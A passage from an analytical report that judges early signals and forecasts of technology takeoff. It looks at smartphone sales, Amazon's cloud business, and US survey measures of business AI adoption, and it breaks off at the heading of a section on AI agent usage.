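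The totals were 23% too low over three years and 30% too low over four. Gartner's September 2010 forecast was 9% too low even for 2010, with only four months of the year left. IDC expected 49% growth in 2011, according to Engadget's *IDC fails to learn from previous mistakes, issues 2015 smartphone predictions* (2011). In February 2012, Gartner expected 39% growth for that year, and the actual figure was 44%. Each time, the forecasters assumed that growth would fall back towards normal sooner than it did. A phone chip supplier who trusted them would have been right to expand but would have run short. A firm that wrote apps for Symbian or Windows Phone would have lost most of its investment.

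The forecasters also had an outside estimate of the ceiling, which the fitted curve lacked. People were already buying about 1.2 billion mobile phones a year in 2009, and nearly every buyer was a potential smartphone owner. That year, Gartner forecast that smartphones would rise from 14% of phone sales to about 37% by 2012, and the actual share was 39%. Its forecast of the number of smartphones sold was too low largely because it underestimated total phone sales.

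Not all the early forecasts of total sales were too low. In February 2004, Symbian's market model, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *Wireless Data Services*, put the company's addressable market in 2008 at 265 million phones, nearly twice the number of smartphones people bought in 2008. In late 2006 an IDC analyst predicted that cumulative smartphone sales would pass 1 billion by 2011, according to Softpedia's *The Number of Symbian Smartphones Shipped Reaches 100 million*. Sales did pass 1 billion in 2011, but the forecast predates the iPhone, so the analyst can't have anticipated what people would buy.

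In Asymco's *The pitfall in platform predictions*, the analyst Horace Dediu explained the errors in platform forecasts. He compared forecasts for 2015 and 2016 from IDC, ABI and Ovum and found that they resembled one another and the trends at the time. But most of the change between 2007 and 2010 had come from the arrival of the iPhone and Android, which extrapolating from 2007 could not have predicted. He saw no reason to rule out another newcomer doing the same by 2016.

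His argument fits the forecasts made before 2010 well. In 2007 ABI expected Symbian's share to fall from 73% to 46% by 2012, mainly because of Linux and Windows Mobile. Android is built on Linux, so ABI was half right about the cause, but it was far off on the size of the fall. The argument fits the 2011 forecasts less well. No newcomer broke through, and the iPhone and Android together took 96% of sales in 2014. IDC and Gartner also weren't extrapolating when they gave Windows Phone a fifth of the market, because Microsoft's share had just halved to 4.2%. They raised it because Nokia had agreed to put Windows on its phones, and they overestimated the effect of that agreement.

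### The lead times

These lead times run to 9 February 2011.

| Method | Date of signal | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth against level, sales to 2009 | none | none | put the peak in 2008 |
| 45% threshold, yearly world sales | February 2011 | 0 months | false alarm in February 2007 |
| 45% threshold, quarterly world sales | May 2010 | 9 months | false alarm in 2006 |
| 45% threshold, iPhone only | March 2009 | 23 months | BlackBerry gave the same signal |
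| 45% threshold, North America only | March 2009 | 23 months | Japan had led in 2006 |
| Entry of new makers | October 2009 | 16 months | Symbian had more models |
| Average handset prices | none | none | left out the cost of data plans |
| Gartner's growth forecast for 2010 | November 2009 | 15 months | too low by a third |

Only the two signals from March 2009 give a lead time close to the two years that a large data centre can take to build. Both depend on having chosen the iPhone or North America in advance, a choice that looks easy in hindsight. An observer who watched every platform and region for growth above 45% would have flagged both the iPhone and BlackBerry on that date, and would later have had to decide whether to trust the signal for Windows Phone.

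## Would the methods have flagged cloud computing early?

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of owning it. Its takeoff is harder to date than that of smartphones because firms can adopt it in stages. A firm might move its email to the cloud one year and its accounts five years later, but a count of adopters changes only with the first move. Spending is a better measure, but Amazon, the largest seller of rented computing, did not publish its cloud revenue for the business's first nine years.

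That business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened in March 2006. Amazon (2015) first reported AWS's sales separately on 23 April 2015, with $1.57 billion for the quarter, up 49% on a year earlier. The lead times below are measured to that date, which is rather late. Firstpost's *Public cloud market set for 'hypergrowth'* (2014) quotes an analyst at Forrester, a research firm, calling cloud services "an undeniable part of the IT landscape" in April 2014. Measuring to April 2014 instead would shorten every lead time by 12 months.

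### Forecasts of the market in 2020

Forrester forecast the size of the public cloud in 2020 three times. The 2011 figures come from Datamation (2011) and Rigsby's *Forrester Predicts SaaS Will Own All Other Cloud Segments*, the 2014 figures from Firstpost, and the last set from Forrester's *Public Cloud Market Will Grow To $236 Billion In 2020* (2016). The outcome in the table is Gartner's (2021) total for 2020. Infrastructure means rented servers and storage, and platforms are ready-made tools for building applications.

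| Figures for 2020 ($ billions) | Whole public cloud | Software | Infrastructure and platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, April 2011 | 159 | 133 | 17 |
| Forrester, April 2014 | 191 | 131 | 44 |
| Forrester, 2016 | 236 | 155 | 64 |
| Gartner's count, April 2021 | 270 | 103 | 106 |

Forrester's totals went from 41% too low to 29% and then 13%, but its software forecasts were too high each time, which hid part of a much larger error in infrastructure and platforms. Even in 2016, with four years to go, its forecast for infrastructure and platforms was about 40% too low.

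The worst miss was in cloud infrastructure. In 2011 Forrester expected that market to grow from $2.9 billion to $5.9 billion in 2014, then shrink to $4.8 billion in 2020. Gartner's most complete count for 2020, released in June 2021, was $64.3 billion, more than 13 times Forrester's forecast.

Forrester designed its method to allow for saturation and falling prices, which many forecasts leave out. It expected adoption to stay high while cheaper hardware drove prices down and shrank the market. It also expected customers to move to virtual private clouds, which are also run by outside providers but offer more privacy than shared public clouds.

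Falling prices shrink a market only if use grows too slowly to offset them. Forrester projected a fall from $5.9 billion to $4.8 billion, or about 3% a year. With prices falling by 25% a year, the market would shrink at that rate only if use grew by just 29% a year. According to Amazon's 2014 results, AWS usage was growing by close to 90% in the last quarter of that year.

Part of the miss may come from definitions. Forrester counted virtual private clouds separately and expected them to bring in $66.4 billion in 2020. If Gartner counted all of that as infrastructure, Forrester's forecast would be slightly too high. But definitions probably don't explain the whole miss, because Forrester treated Amazon's rented servers as the original model for public infrastructure. Gartner put Amazon's infrastructure revenue at $26.2 billion in 2020, more than five times Forrester's forecast for all public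 infrastructure.

Gartner's definitions also changed. Gartner (2016) forecast a 2016 total of $204 billion, including $90.3 billion of online advertising, but the 2020 total has no advertising line. Comparing the two totals directly gives growth of 7% a year, while leaving advertising out of the 2016 total gives 24%.

Revisions were also much larger than for smartphone sales. Gartner (2017) estimated the 2016 infrastructure market at $22.1 billion, and Gartner (2018) lowered that estimate to $18.2 billion.

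Gartner did better than Forrester at short range. In September 2012 it expected infrastructure to grow 45.4% that year, to $6.2 billion, according to *Public Cloud Services Market Growing Faster Than Expected* (Preimesberger, 2012). Actual growth was 42.4%, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*. Gartner also expected infrastructure to be almost as large as software by 2016, but in 2020 it was only 58% of software's size.

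### Amazon's "Other" line

Until 2015 Amazon reported its cloud sales (AWS) within a line called "Other", together with advertising and credit-card agreements. In the first quarter of 2014 the North American part of this line was $1,204 million. When Amazon reported AWS separately a year later, the new breakdown showed that AWS had accounted for $1,050 million of it, or 87%.

Outsiders could have come close to that figure. High Tech in the Hub's *amazon other growth* (2014) notes that the line was $58 million in the first quarter of 2006, when AWS had barely opened. An outsider who assumed that the rest of the line never grew would have put AWS at $1,146 million in early 2014, 9% too high. DevX's *Amazon Web Services Revenue Continues to Climb* reports that Technology Business Research, a firm that followed Amazon closely, estimated AWS's share of the line at 84% in late 2013.

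The same subtraction was much less reliable in 2010, when the other businesses made up more of the line. Estimates of AWS's revenue for that year ranged from $500 million, by the bank UBS, to $695 million, in The Register's *Can Amazon become the biggest platform peddler in the world?* (2012).

The table compares estimates of AWS's annual revenue with its actual revenue. om.co's *How Big is Amazon's Cloud Computing Business?* reports the UBS forecast, and Quartz's *Amazon is about to reveal one of its biggest secrets* (2015) reports the Bernstein and Cowen forecasts. Actual revenue for 2014 is from Quartz (2015), and for 2015 from Nextgov's *Amazon Web Services Is Now an $8 Billion-a-Year Cloud-Computing Machine* (2016). For 2013, the table gives only an upper limit, which is all the revenue in Amazon's North American "Other" line.

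| Estimate | Year it covers | Estimate ($ billions) | Outcome ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, August 2010 | 2014 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Cloudscaling's *AMZN Other Revenue in 2011* (2011) | 2013 | 4 | below 3.7 |
| High Tech in the Hub, January 2014 | 2014 | over 5 | 4.6 |
| Bernstein, April 2015 | 2014 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Bernstein, April 2015 | 2015 | 7.3 | almost 8 |
| Cowen, April 2015 | 2015 | 5.9 | almost 8 |

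Bernstein's estimate for the year that had just ended was almost exactly right, but the forecasts for 2015, published within days of it, were too low. UBS's four-year forecast was 45% too low. Nowcasts of GDP show the same pattern.

Outsiders also had little idea of AWS's profit, since the line contained only sales. The Register thought AWS might well be losing money in 2012. *Amazon Web Services is a $5 billion business* (Darrow, 2015) reports that Deutsche Bank still believed AWS was unprofitable shortly before the disclosure. In fact, AWS made an operating profit of $265 million, or 17% of sales, in the first quarter of 2015.

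A growth threshold doesn't require an estimate of AWS's share. The "Other" line would have crossed the 45% a year used in the smartphone test by October 2011 at the latest, 42 months before the disclosure. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Cloud Revenue Skyrockets* reported that the line grew 70% in the third quarter of that year.

But the threshold would have misled an observer in 2014. Revenue growth in the North American line fell from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, after Google began undercutting AWS on price. In the fourth quarter, usage grew close to 90% while revenue in the line grew 43%, so the average price per unit of use probably fell by about a quarter. An observer who watched only revenue might have concluded that the takeoff was ending, but AWS's revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2015.

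Nobody outside Amazon had these sales figures, so outsiders could not have fitted a Bass curve to them. The Register published yearly estimates from 2007 onwards, but it produced them by assuming very fast early growth that slowed later. A curve fitted to those estimates would mostly have reproduced that assumption.

### Bandwidth, stored objects and server launches

Amazon published figures on the use of its cloud services 87 months before it published figures on their revenue. In January 2008 it announced that its rented servers and storage had used more bandwidth in the previous quarter than all its shopping websites combined.

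That announcement was hard to interpret. Amazon called bandwidth an indicator of adoption, but bandwidth measures intensity of use, and a few customers with popular videos could have produced much of the traffic. Amazon also gave no growth rate or absolute figure. Miller (2008), in *AWS Growth*, found the growth unsurprising because the service hosted content for 330,000 registered developers.

The number of registered developers was a weak measure of adoption, because someone who registers may never use the service. It had risen by about 10% in a quarter, or 46% a year, which just passes the threshold. Amazon later switched to counting accounts active in the past month, including free ones, and had more than a million by the end of 2014. The two counts measure different things, so comparing them can't show how fast the number of customers grew in between.

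Amazon's storage service, S3, gave a better series. Customers store data in S3 as objects, which are files of any size. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists the number of objects stored at the end of each year through 2010, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Growth for 2011* adds the figure for 2011.

| End of year | Objects in S3 (billions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.9 | |
| 2007 | 14 | 383% |
| 2008 | 40 | 186% |
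| 2009 | 102 | 155% |
| 2010 | 262 | 157% |
| 2011 | 762 | 191% |

An observer could have flagged cloud computing from two counts, without the full table. Amazon announced 40 billion objects in February 2009, and the count had reached 64 billion by August, according to Jones in *Amazon's Cloud May Provision 50,000 VMs a Day*. That is 60% growth in about half a year, which gives a lead time of 68 months.

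Extrapolating the number of objects stored in S3 worked well for a year ahead. CIO Insight's *1 Trillion Objects to Be Stored by Amazon S3 by 2012* (2011) reported a projection of 668 billion objects for the end of 2011, which was 12% too low. Plotting growth against level to find a ceiling worked as badly as it did for smartphones. A line through the growth rates for 2007 and 2008 reaches zero at about 24 billion objects, although S3 already held 40 billion. After that, growth stopped slowing, so the later points gave no ceiling.

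Object counts could not show how much the market was worth. Between 2008 and 2011, the number of objects in S3 rose 19-fold, while The Register's estimate of AWS's revenue rose sixfold. Prices fell, the average size of an object may have changed, and S3 was only one of many AWS services.

Outsiders also found a measure that Amazon had not meant to publish. Guy Rosen, a cloud technologist, worked out that the identification code of each rented server hid a serial number, so comparing codes a day apart gave the number of servers customers had launched in between. The daily count was about 50,000 in one region in September 2009, and Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon EC2 Adding 50,000 Instances A Day* (2009) put the total launched since the service began at 8.4 million.

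A senior Amazon official objected that launches could not be used to measure customers, servers or revenue, since one customer might start and stop the same server many times a day. Rosen replied that the change over time was still informative, like an unlabelled dashboard dial that shoots up when the car goes faster. *Estimating the size of Amazon Web Services using instances* (O'Hara, 2010) reports that when Rosen repeated the count in December 2010, it had reached 150,000 on some days. This comparison gives a lead time of 52 months.

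Rosen's argument holds only if customers keep using servers in the same way. If they began renting servers for minutes instead of days, launches would rise without any growth in computing. Amazon could also have ended the series at any time by changing its codes.

### Prices, capital spending and rivals

In 2010, GamesBeat's *Amazon Web Services sees $500M revenues, partly due to social games* reported that Amazon had made about nine price cuts in 18 months. In the research on household goods, falling prices often preceded takeoff. But Forrester took falling prices as a reason to expect a smaller market, so the same evidence could support opposite forecasts.

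The number of price cuts also doesn't show how far prices fell. When om.co published the UBS estimates, a telecoms entrepreneur complained in the comments that Amazon still charged 10 cents an hour for basic computing, the same as in 2006. By 2014 Amazon was cutting prices partly in response to competitors, so the cuts no longer reflected only its own falling costs.

Amazon's capital spending gave a clear but late signal. Purchases of property and equipment, plus equipment acquired under capital leases, came to $5.3 billion in 2013 and $7.0 billion in the year to June 2014. Amazon published the second figure in late July 2014, giving a lead time of nine months. Earlier figures may have given a longer lead time. The totals also include spending on warehouses, where Amazon was installing thousands of robots, and Amazon didn't say how much went to data centres.

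The arrival of large firms was an earlier warning sign. Early in 2011 the telephone company Verizon bought Terremark, which ran data centres, for $1.4 billion, and in April its rival CenturyLink bought Savvis, a similar business, for $2.5 billion. Counting from April, the lead time is 48 months.

The buyers were right about the market, but neither was among the five largest infrastructure providers in 2020. Around the same time, Iron Mountain and two smaller companies closed their cloud storage services, even though the number of objects stored in S3 nearly tripled that year. S3's growth was therefore a poor guide to the prospects of cloud storage companies in general.

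### Official surveys

Statistics offices were late to ask firms about the cloud. Istat's *ICT usage in enterprises* reports that the European Union's yearly survey of computer use in firms added a special section on it in 2014, eight years after AWS opened. Statistics Norway's *Three in ten enterprises use cloud computing* (2014) came out on 1 October, almost seven months before Amazon's disclosure, and EUbusiness' *ICT usage in enterprises in 2014* (2014) covered the EU-wide results on 10 December, just over four months before the disclosure.

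Out-Law reports that the EU survey found 19% of firms with at least ten employees used cloud services, most of them for email and storing documents. Only 46% of those users, or about 9% of all firms, also ran things like accounting or customer management in the cloud. Interoperable Europe puts cloud use at 45% of information and communication firms, against 14% to 20% in most other industries. An observer could have concluded that the cloud was still niche or already common, depending on the definition. The survey had not included a section on cloud use before, so there was no earlier figure from which to calculate growth.

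Official US figures came much later. The Census Bureau first asked firms about digital technology in its 2018 survey, which covered their activity in 2017. The Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) appeared in November. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, a detailed analysis by Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), followed a month later, more than five years after Amazon's disclosure. The survey's technology questions change every year, so the Census Bureau (2021) did not plan to ask about the cloud again until the topic came up again in the rotation.

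Surveys of buyers' plans came out sooner but were too optimistic. In Gartner's survey of 2,014 chief information officers, which Datamation reported in 2011, 3% had more than half of their infrastructure and applications in the cloud, and that share was expected to reach 46% by 2015. In early 2014, fewer than a fifth of European firms used any cloud service, though this is not a fair comparison because the surveyed officers mostly ran large IT budgets.

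### Which signals came first

| Signal | Date | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth above Amazon's own websites | January 2008 | 87 months | a single comparison |
| Objects in S3 | August 2009 | 68 months | no link to revenue |
| Frequent price cuts | 2010 | over 4 years | also a reason to expect a smaller market |
| Server launches | December 2010 | 52 months | one server can count many times |
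| Telephone companies buy data-centre firms | April 2011 | 48 months | none became a leading provider |
| 45% threshold on "Other" | October 2011 | 42 months | fell below 45% in mid-2014 |
| Gartner's forecast of 45% growth | September 2012 | 31 months | definitions and later revisions |
| Capital spending | July 2014 | 9 months | includes warehouses |
| Norwegian survey | October 2014 | 7 months | no growth rate |
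| EU survey | December 2014 | 4 months | no growth rate |
| US survey | November 2020 | 67 months late | no growth rate |

Repeated counts of use, above all the S3 series, worked best. The bandwidth announcement came earlier, but nobody could calculate a growth rate from it. The S3 count rose when existing AWS customers stored more, not only when new ones joined. Price cuts didn't reduce the count, but they made the revenue line look weak in 2014. The main drawback is that Amazon chose which figures to publish, and a company has an incentive to announce counts that are growing fast and withhold those that aren't.

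The "Other" line came later but was harder to dismiss, because it measured what customers paid and Amazon had to report it every quarter, even when the figures were poor. By October 2011 both series were growing well above 45% a year. A company that needed two years to build a data centre could have waited for both and still had eighteen months to spare.

That company could not have worked out how much to build from either series. The S3 count for 2010 was already public when Forrester forecast in April 2011 that infrastructure revenue would peak within a few years. Forrester was wrong because it underestimated how much more computing customers would buy as it got cheaper, and a count of stored objects doesn't measure that.

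## How AI adoption is measured and whether surveys have predicted it

Statistics offices took eight years or more to start asking firms about the cloud, but they were much quicker with AI. The US Census Bureau has asked American firms about their AI use every two weeks since September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. It also asks whether they expect to use AI within six months, which provides a regular official record of buyers' plans that the smartphone and cloud tests lacked. The surveys cover every kind of AI, from chatbots to image recognition, so the share of reported use that involves agents is unknown.

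### Four surveys

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has by far the largest sample. Each year the bureau picks about 1.2 million employers outside farming and divides them into six groups (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). It contacts one group every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions once every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and the response rate fell from about 16% in the winter of 2023–24 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024) to around 10% two winters later (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

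The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) covers people instead of firms. Since August 2024, three economists have used it to ask 5,000 to 6,000 Americans every quarter whether they use generative AI, which writes text or makes images, for their job. The Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), run by the Atlanta Fed, covers executives. In November 2025, 1,032 of them answered a question about which of seven technologies their firms used. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work.

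The first three gave very different results at the end of 2025, according to figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| RPS | workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| SBU, language models only | workers whose employer uses them | 54% |
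| SBU, any AI | workers whose employer uses it | 78% |

Most of these measures have risen since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that lists every BTOS result, shows use by US firms rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, updated on 18 November 2026, shows use at work climbing towards 50% of workers in both the RPS and Gallup surveys. A third survey of workers, by Hartley and colleagues, shows use at work falling, which on its own would suggest that adoption had peaked.

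### Why the figures ran from 18% to 78%

Allen thinks the estimates differ mainly because the surveys count different things. The BTOS gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a national bank. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms, but they employ 56% of workers and use AI the most. The SBU weights each firm by its number of employees, so its figure is roughly the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI.

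Weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests. Bonney and colleagues found that weighting the BTOS figure for the winter of 2025–26 by employment raised it from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the BTOS and the SBU. The other 46 must come from who answers and what they are asked.

The SBU shows executives a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a firm that has used machine learning to spot fraud for ten years counts as an AI user. The BTOS asks one general question, and Allen suggests that firms may take it to mean substantial use. Some BTOS respondents may also not know the answer. About 10% to 11% chose "do not know" in late 2025, but even if all of them worked at firms using AI, the BTOS figure would still have been under 30%.

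In the 2026 study by Bonney and colleagues, 18% of firms said they used AI in at least one business function, but 23% said in the same questionnaire that their workers used it for some task. Some firms apparently don't count employees' use of AI on their own.

A survey can understate adoption and still catch a takeoff if it understates it by the same proportion every year. But the surveys also differ on growth. Allen reports that BTOS adoption grew 68% in the year to September 2025, while work use in the RPS grew 31% in the year to November. Under the 45% threshold from the smartphone and cloud tests, only the BTOS growth counts as a signal. Both growth rates could be right, since many workers were using chatbots before their employers adopted AI.

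AI use is less intensive than any of these adoption figures suggest. Only 12% of workers in the RPS had used generative AI every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### The break in November 2025

Until the autumn of 2025 the BTOS asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". That left out firms that used it only to write adverts or check invoices. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17.3%.

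Hardly any of the jump was new adoption. Under the old wording, the share had been rising by 3.9 points a year, so two months of growth would have added well under a point. The exact size of the wording effect is unknown because a government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, and the bureau never asked the old and new questions at the same time.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used European data to predict the effect of asking American firms about any use of AI, rather than only its use in production. Europe's main survey covers both, and the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. Applied to the American production figure for early 2025, that relationship implied that 34% of firms used AI for some purpose. The share measured with the new question was half that, even though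 firms answered it months later. The European survey names eight technologies, which probably reminds firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

Fitting a curve across the change in survey wording requires joining the two series, and the method determines whether growth passes the 45% threshold. Under the old wording, use rose from about 5.7% in September 2024 to 9.6% a year later. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 keeps the growth rate at 68%. Adding seven points to each, assuming a fixed group of firms had been using AI outside production all along, gives a rise from 12.7% to 16.6%, which is 31% growth.

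Allen found that the new wording raised the figure by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction factor fits every industry. Ignoring the change in wording is worse than using a single factor, because a curve fitted to the raw figures would show the jump as the sharpest takeoff in the series. The remaining option is to start the series again in November 2025, which leaves less than a year of comparable data.

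The break also makes it impossible to tell whether an earlier dip in AI use would have lasted. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025. It showed AI use at firms with 250 or more employees falling from around 14% to 12%, which looked like the start of saturation, but the survey question changed two months later. Under the new wording, use at those firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

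The bureau made a second change on 19 October 2026, when it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order. The national figure was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it, so this change seems to have had little effect.

### An acceleration in 2026

The results published every two weeks fluctuate, partly because a different sixth of the sample answers each time. In early February 2026 the national figure fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, and when the same group of firms answered again 12 weeks later, the result was also lower than those just before and after it. Averaging six consecutive results gives every group equal weight. The averages below use Kent Applied's list and stop before the second change of wording.

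| Six results ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise since previous average | Yearly growth at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points | 28% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points | 50% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 64% |

Adoption therefore sped up through the year. Each average is based on roughly 100,000 answers, so chance alone can't explain the acceleration. The last row comes from a new yearly sample, which could account for some of the final rise, but the figure also rose from 21.8% to 24.6% within that sample.

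Small firms probably contributed a lot to the acceleration. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May, and reported that less than 20% of firms with fewer than five employees used AI. By October, that smallest group had reached 23%, according to Willison's averages. These firms are 57% of all firms, so they can raise the BTOS figure quickly while adding very little to total spending on AI, which gives a supplier of computing power reason to discount the acceleration.

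The threshold doesn't give a clear answer either. Growth from November 2025 to November 2026 was 44.5%, just short of 45%. Under the old wording, growth had already been about 55% in the year to September 2024, when fewer than 6% of firms used AI. The rule would have given a signal in 2024 and another in 2025, but it gives none now.

### What firms planned and what they did

The question about whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months looks like a good leading indicator. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, shifted the answers forward by six months and found that they matched actual use well. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise faster in August 2024. Actual use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025, when it began to rise faster too.

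That is a success, but the usable warning was shorter than six months. He found the change of slope afterwards, with more than a year of later data. Someone reading the results as they came out would have needed several to tell a new trend from a blip, which leaves perhaps three months of warning.

The table compares plans with outcomes over the whole period. The plans come from Bonney and colleagues' two studies, Allen, Goldschlag and the Census Bureau. The 2026 outcomes come from Kent Applied's list, and the 2024 outcome follows from Allen's growth figures.

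| When firms were asked | Share expecting to use AI within six months | Share using it six months later | Error in the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 0.9 points too high |
| Early 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | close |
| Mid-November 2025 | about 21% | 20.6% | under 1 point too high |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 21.1% | about 1 point too high |
| April 2026 | at most 23% | 24.6% | at least 1 point too low |

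A conference poster by Bonney and colleagues also gives 22% as a forecast for autumn 2026. By October the actual figure was more than two percentage points higher. But the poster's estimate of current use is 18%, which matches what firms reported over the winter, not the 19.8% they reported in April. If the 22% also dates from the winter, its six-month forecast period ended in the summer, and the fourth row is the fairer comparison.

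Sampling error explains some of these misses. With about 20,000 answers and a share near 20%, each result has a standard error of about 0.3 points from chance alone, and weighting for non-response raises it. The gap between a plan and a later result therefore has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The mid-November 2025 miss could easily be chance, and the next one is borderline. The 2024 miss is several times too large to be chance, because far fewer firms used AI then, which made the estimates more precise. The last miss is also too large to be chance, and it matters most because firms failed to foresee their own acceleration.

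Forecasters care about the change in adoption, so an error of one percentage point can matter even when 20% of firms use AI. In February 2024, when 5.4% of firms used AI, firms expected that share to rise by 1.2 points, but it rose by about 0.3. Assuming no change would have been more accurate. In the three comparisons from 2026, firms' plans were much more accurate than assuming no change, which would have missed by more than three points. But the plans were no better than extending the recent trend in a straight line. Extending the trend from November to April by another six months gives about 22.8% for October, which is nearly the same as the firms' forecast and wrong by about as much.

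Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the BEA, ran a fuller version of this test in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption first fell short of plans, then briefly exceeded them, and more recently ran close to them. The BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of under two points, with large differences between industries.

TechInformed reports some of the paper's figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew 14%. This appears to conflict with Bonney and colleagues' 2024 study, in which use rose from 3.7% to 5.4%, or about 46%, over nearly the same months, so the size of the 2023 forecast error is uncertain. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance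 and professional services, two of the heaviest users, still underestimated their own growth.

Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms may be learning to judge their uses for AI, but they want more data to confirm this. Later results count against it, because firms' plans were accurate while adoption rose steadily but fell behind when it sped up. A forecast that assumes the next half-year will look like the last one would show the same pattern. Either way, the survey question looks only six months ahead, which is too little notice for building a data centre.

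Between May and July 2026, researchers asked executives in seven countries to forecast their firms' AI use three years ahead. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In most of those countries, including the United States, executives expected fewer firms to use generative AI than did at the time. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2029. They contrast with the BTOS, in which more firms expected to use AI in six months than were already using it. Buyers of cloud computing, however, were too optimistic in 2011.

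### Curves fitted to AI adoption

In Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, the task was to estimate how quickly agents would reach 236 occupations in five American cities. That requires an adoption curve, and they chose the logistic:

share of adopters = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection point in the strict sense, and k sets the speed. This is a Bass curve in which everyone adopts by imitation. Adoption takes about 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which makes different values of k easy to compare.

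| Basis for k | k | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of job adverts on Indeed, weekly, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 34 |
| McKinsey's survey of AI use in companies, yearly, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Value chosen for the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gartner's forecast for agents in business software | 2.1 | 2 |

The McKinsey fit uses nine points and has an R² of 0.70, so the curve accounts for 70% of the variation, which is poor for a series with a strong upward trend. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that company adoption did not follow a clean S-curve in those years. If the ceiling were known and the fit were a straight line on a logit scale, an R² of 0.70 from nine points would give a 95% range for k of roughly 0.10 to 0.40. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling could then take 11 to 42 years. With the ceiling unknown, the range is wider, for the same reasons that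 early Bass fits are unreliable.

More frequent data did not help. The job-advert series has 373 weekly points, but the logistic curve fitted to it has an R² of only 0.39 and an inflection point in 2030. Neighbouring weeks are nearly identical, so the series holds far less information than its length suggests. The fit also misses the recent surge, which a forecaster would most want to catch. AI's share of adverts rose 78% in eleven months, from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026, while a logistic curve with a k of 0.13 can never grow faster than 14% a year. Adverts for AI skills also measure demand for AI workers, which may move quite differently from the use of agents.

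The value at the other end, 2.1, comes from a forecast rather than a fit to data. Gartner forecast that 40% of business applications would contain agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025, and Gupta and Kumar calculated k from that rise. The forecast can soon be checked, but it counts software products that include an agent, whether or not any customer uses it.

They picked a speed (k) of 0.85 because it lies between the two extremes, and their results depend heavily on it. In their test for the Bay Area, the share of occupations passing their threshold for moderate risk by 2027 was 2.5% with k at 0.40, 71% at 0.85 and 87% at 1.20. The slowest of these speeds is three times the value from the job adverts, although they describe the test as bracketing that value. Their ranking of the cities was the same at every speed they tested, but their curves can't support any stronger conclusion.

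The BTOS is a better series for this purpose because it has a large sample and a plain question, but the curve fitted to it is still unstable. If the ceiling is 100% of firms, the four averages for 2026 imply a k of 0.30 between the first and second, 0.51 between the second and third, and 0.64 between the third and fourth. An analyst's estimate of the time needed to climb from 10% to 90% of firms would have fallen from about 15 years in April to about seven in October.

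The assumed ceiling on adoption matters just as much. If every firm eventually adopts, the latest k puts the inflection point, after which growth slows, in mid-2028. If only 40% of firms ever adopt, about the current rate among the largest firms, the inflection point came in May 2026, when use passed 20%.

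## Usage signals of AI agents

Surveys of AI adoption don't separate agents from other kinds of AI, so agent use could grow quickly without changing the overall adoption figure much. Suppliers can identify agent use in their own records, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of those records. But people disagree about what an agent is, and the choice of definition can change the count by a factor of fifty.

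### What counts as an agent

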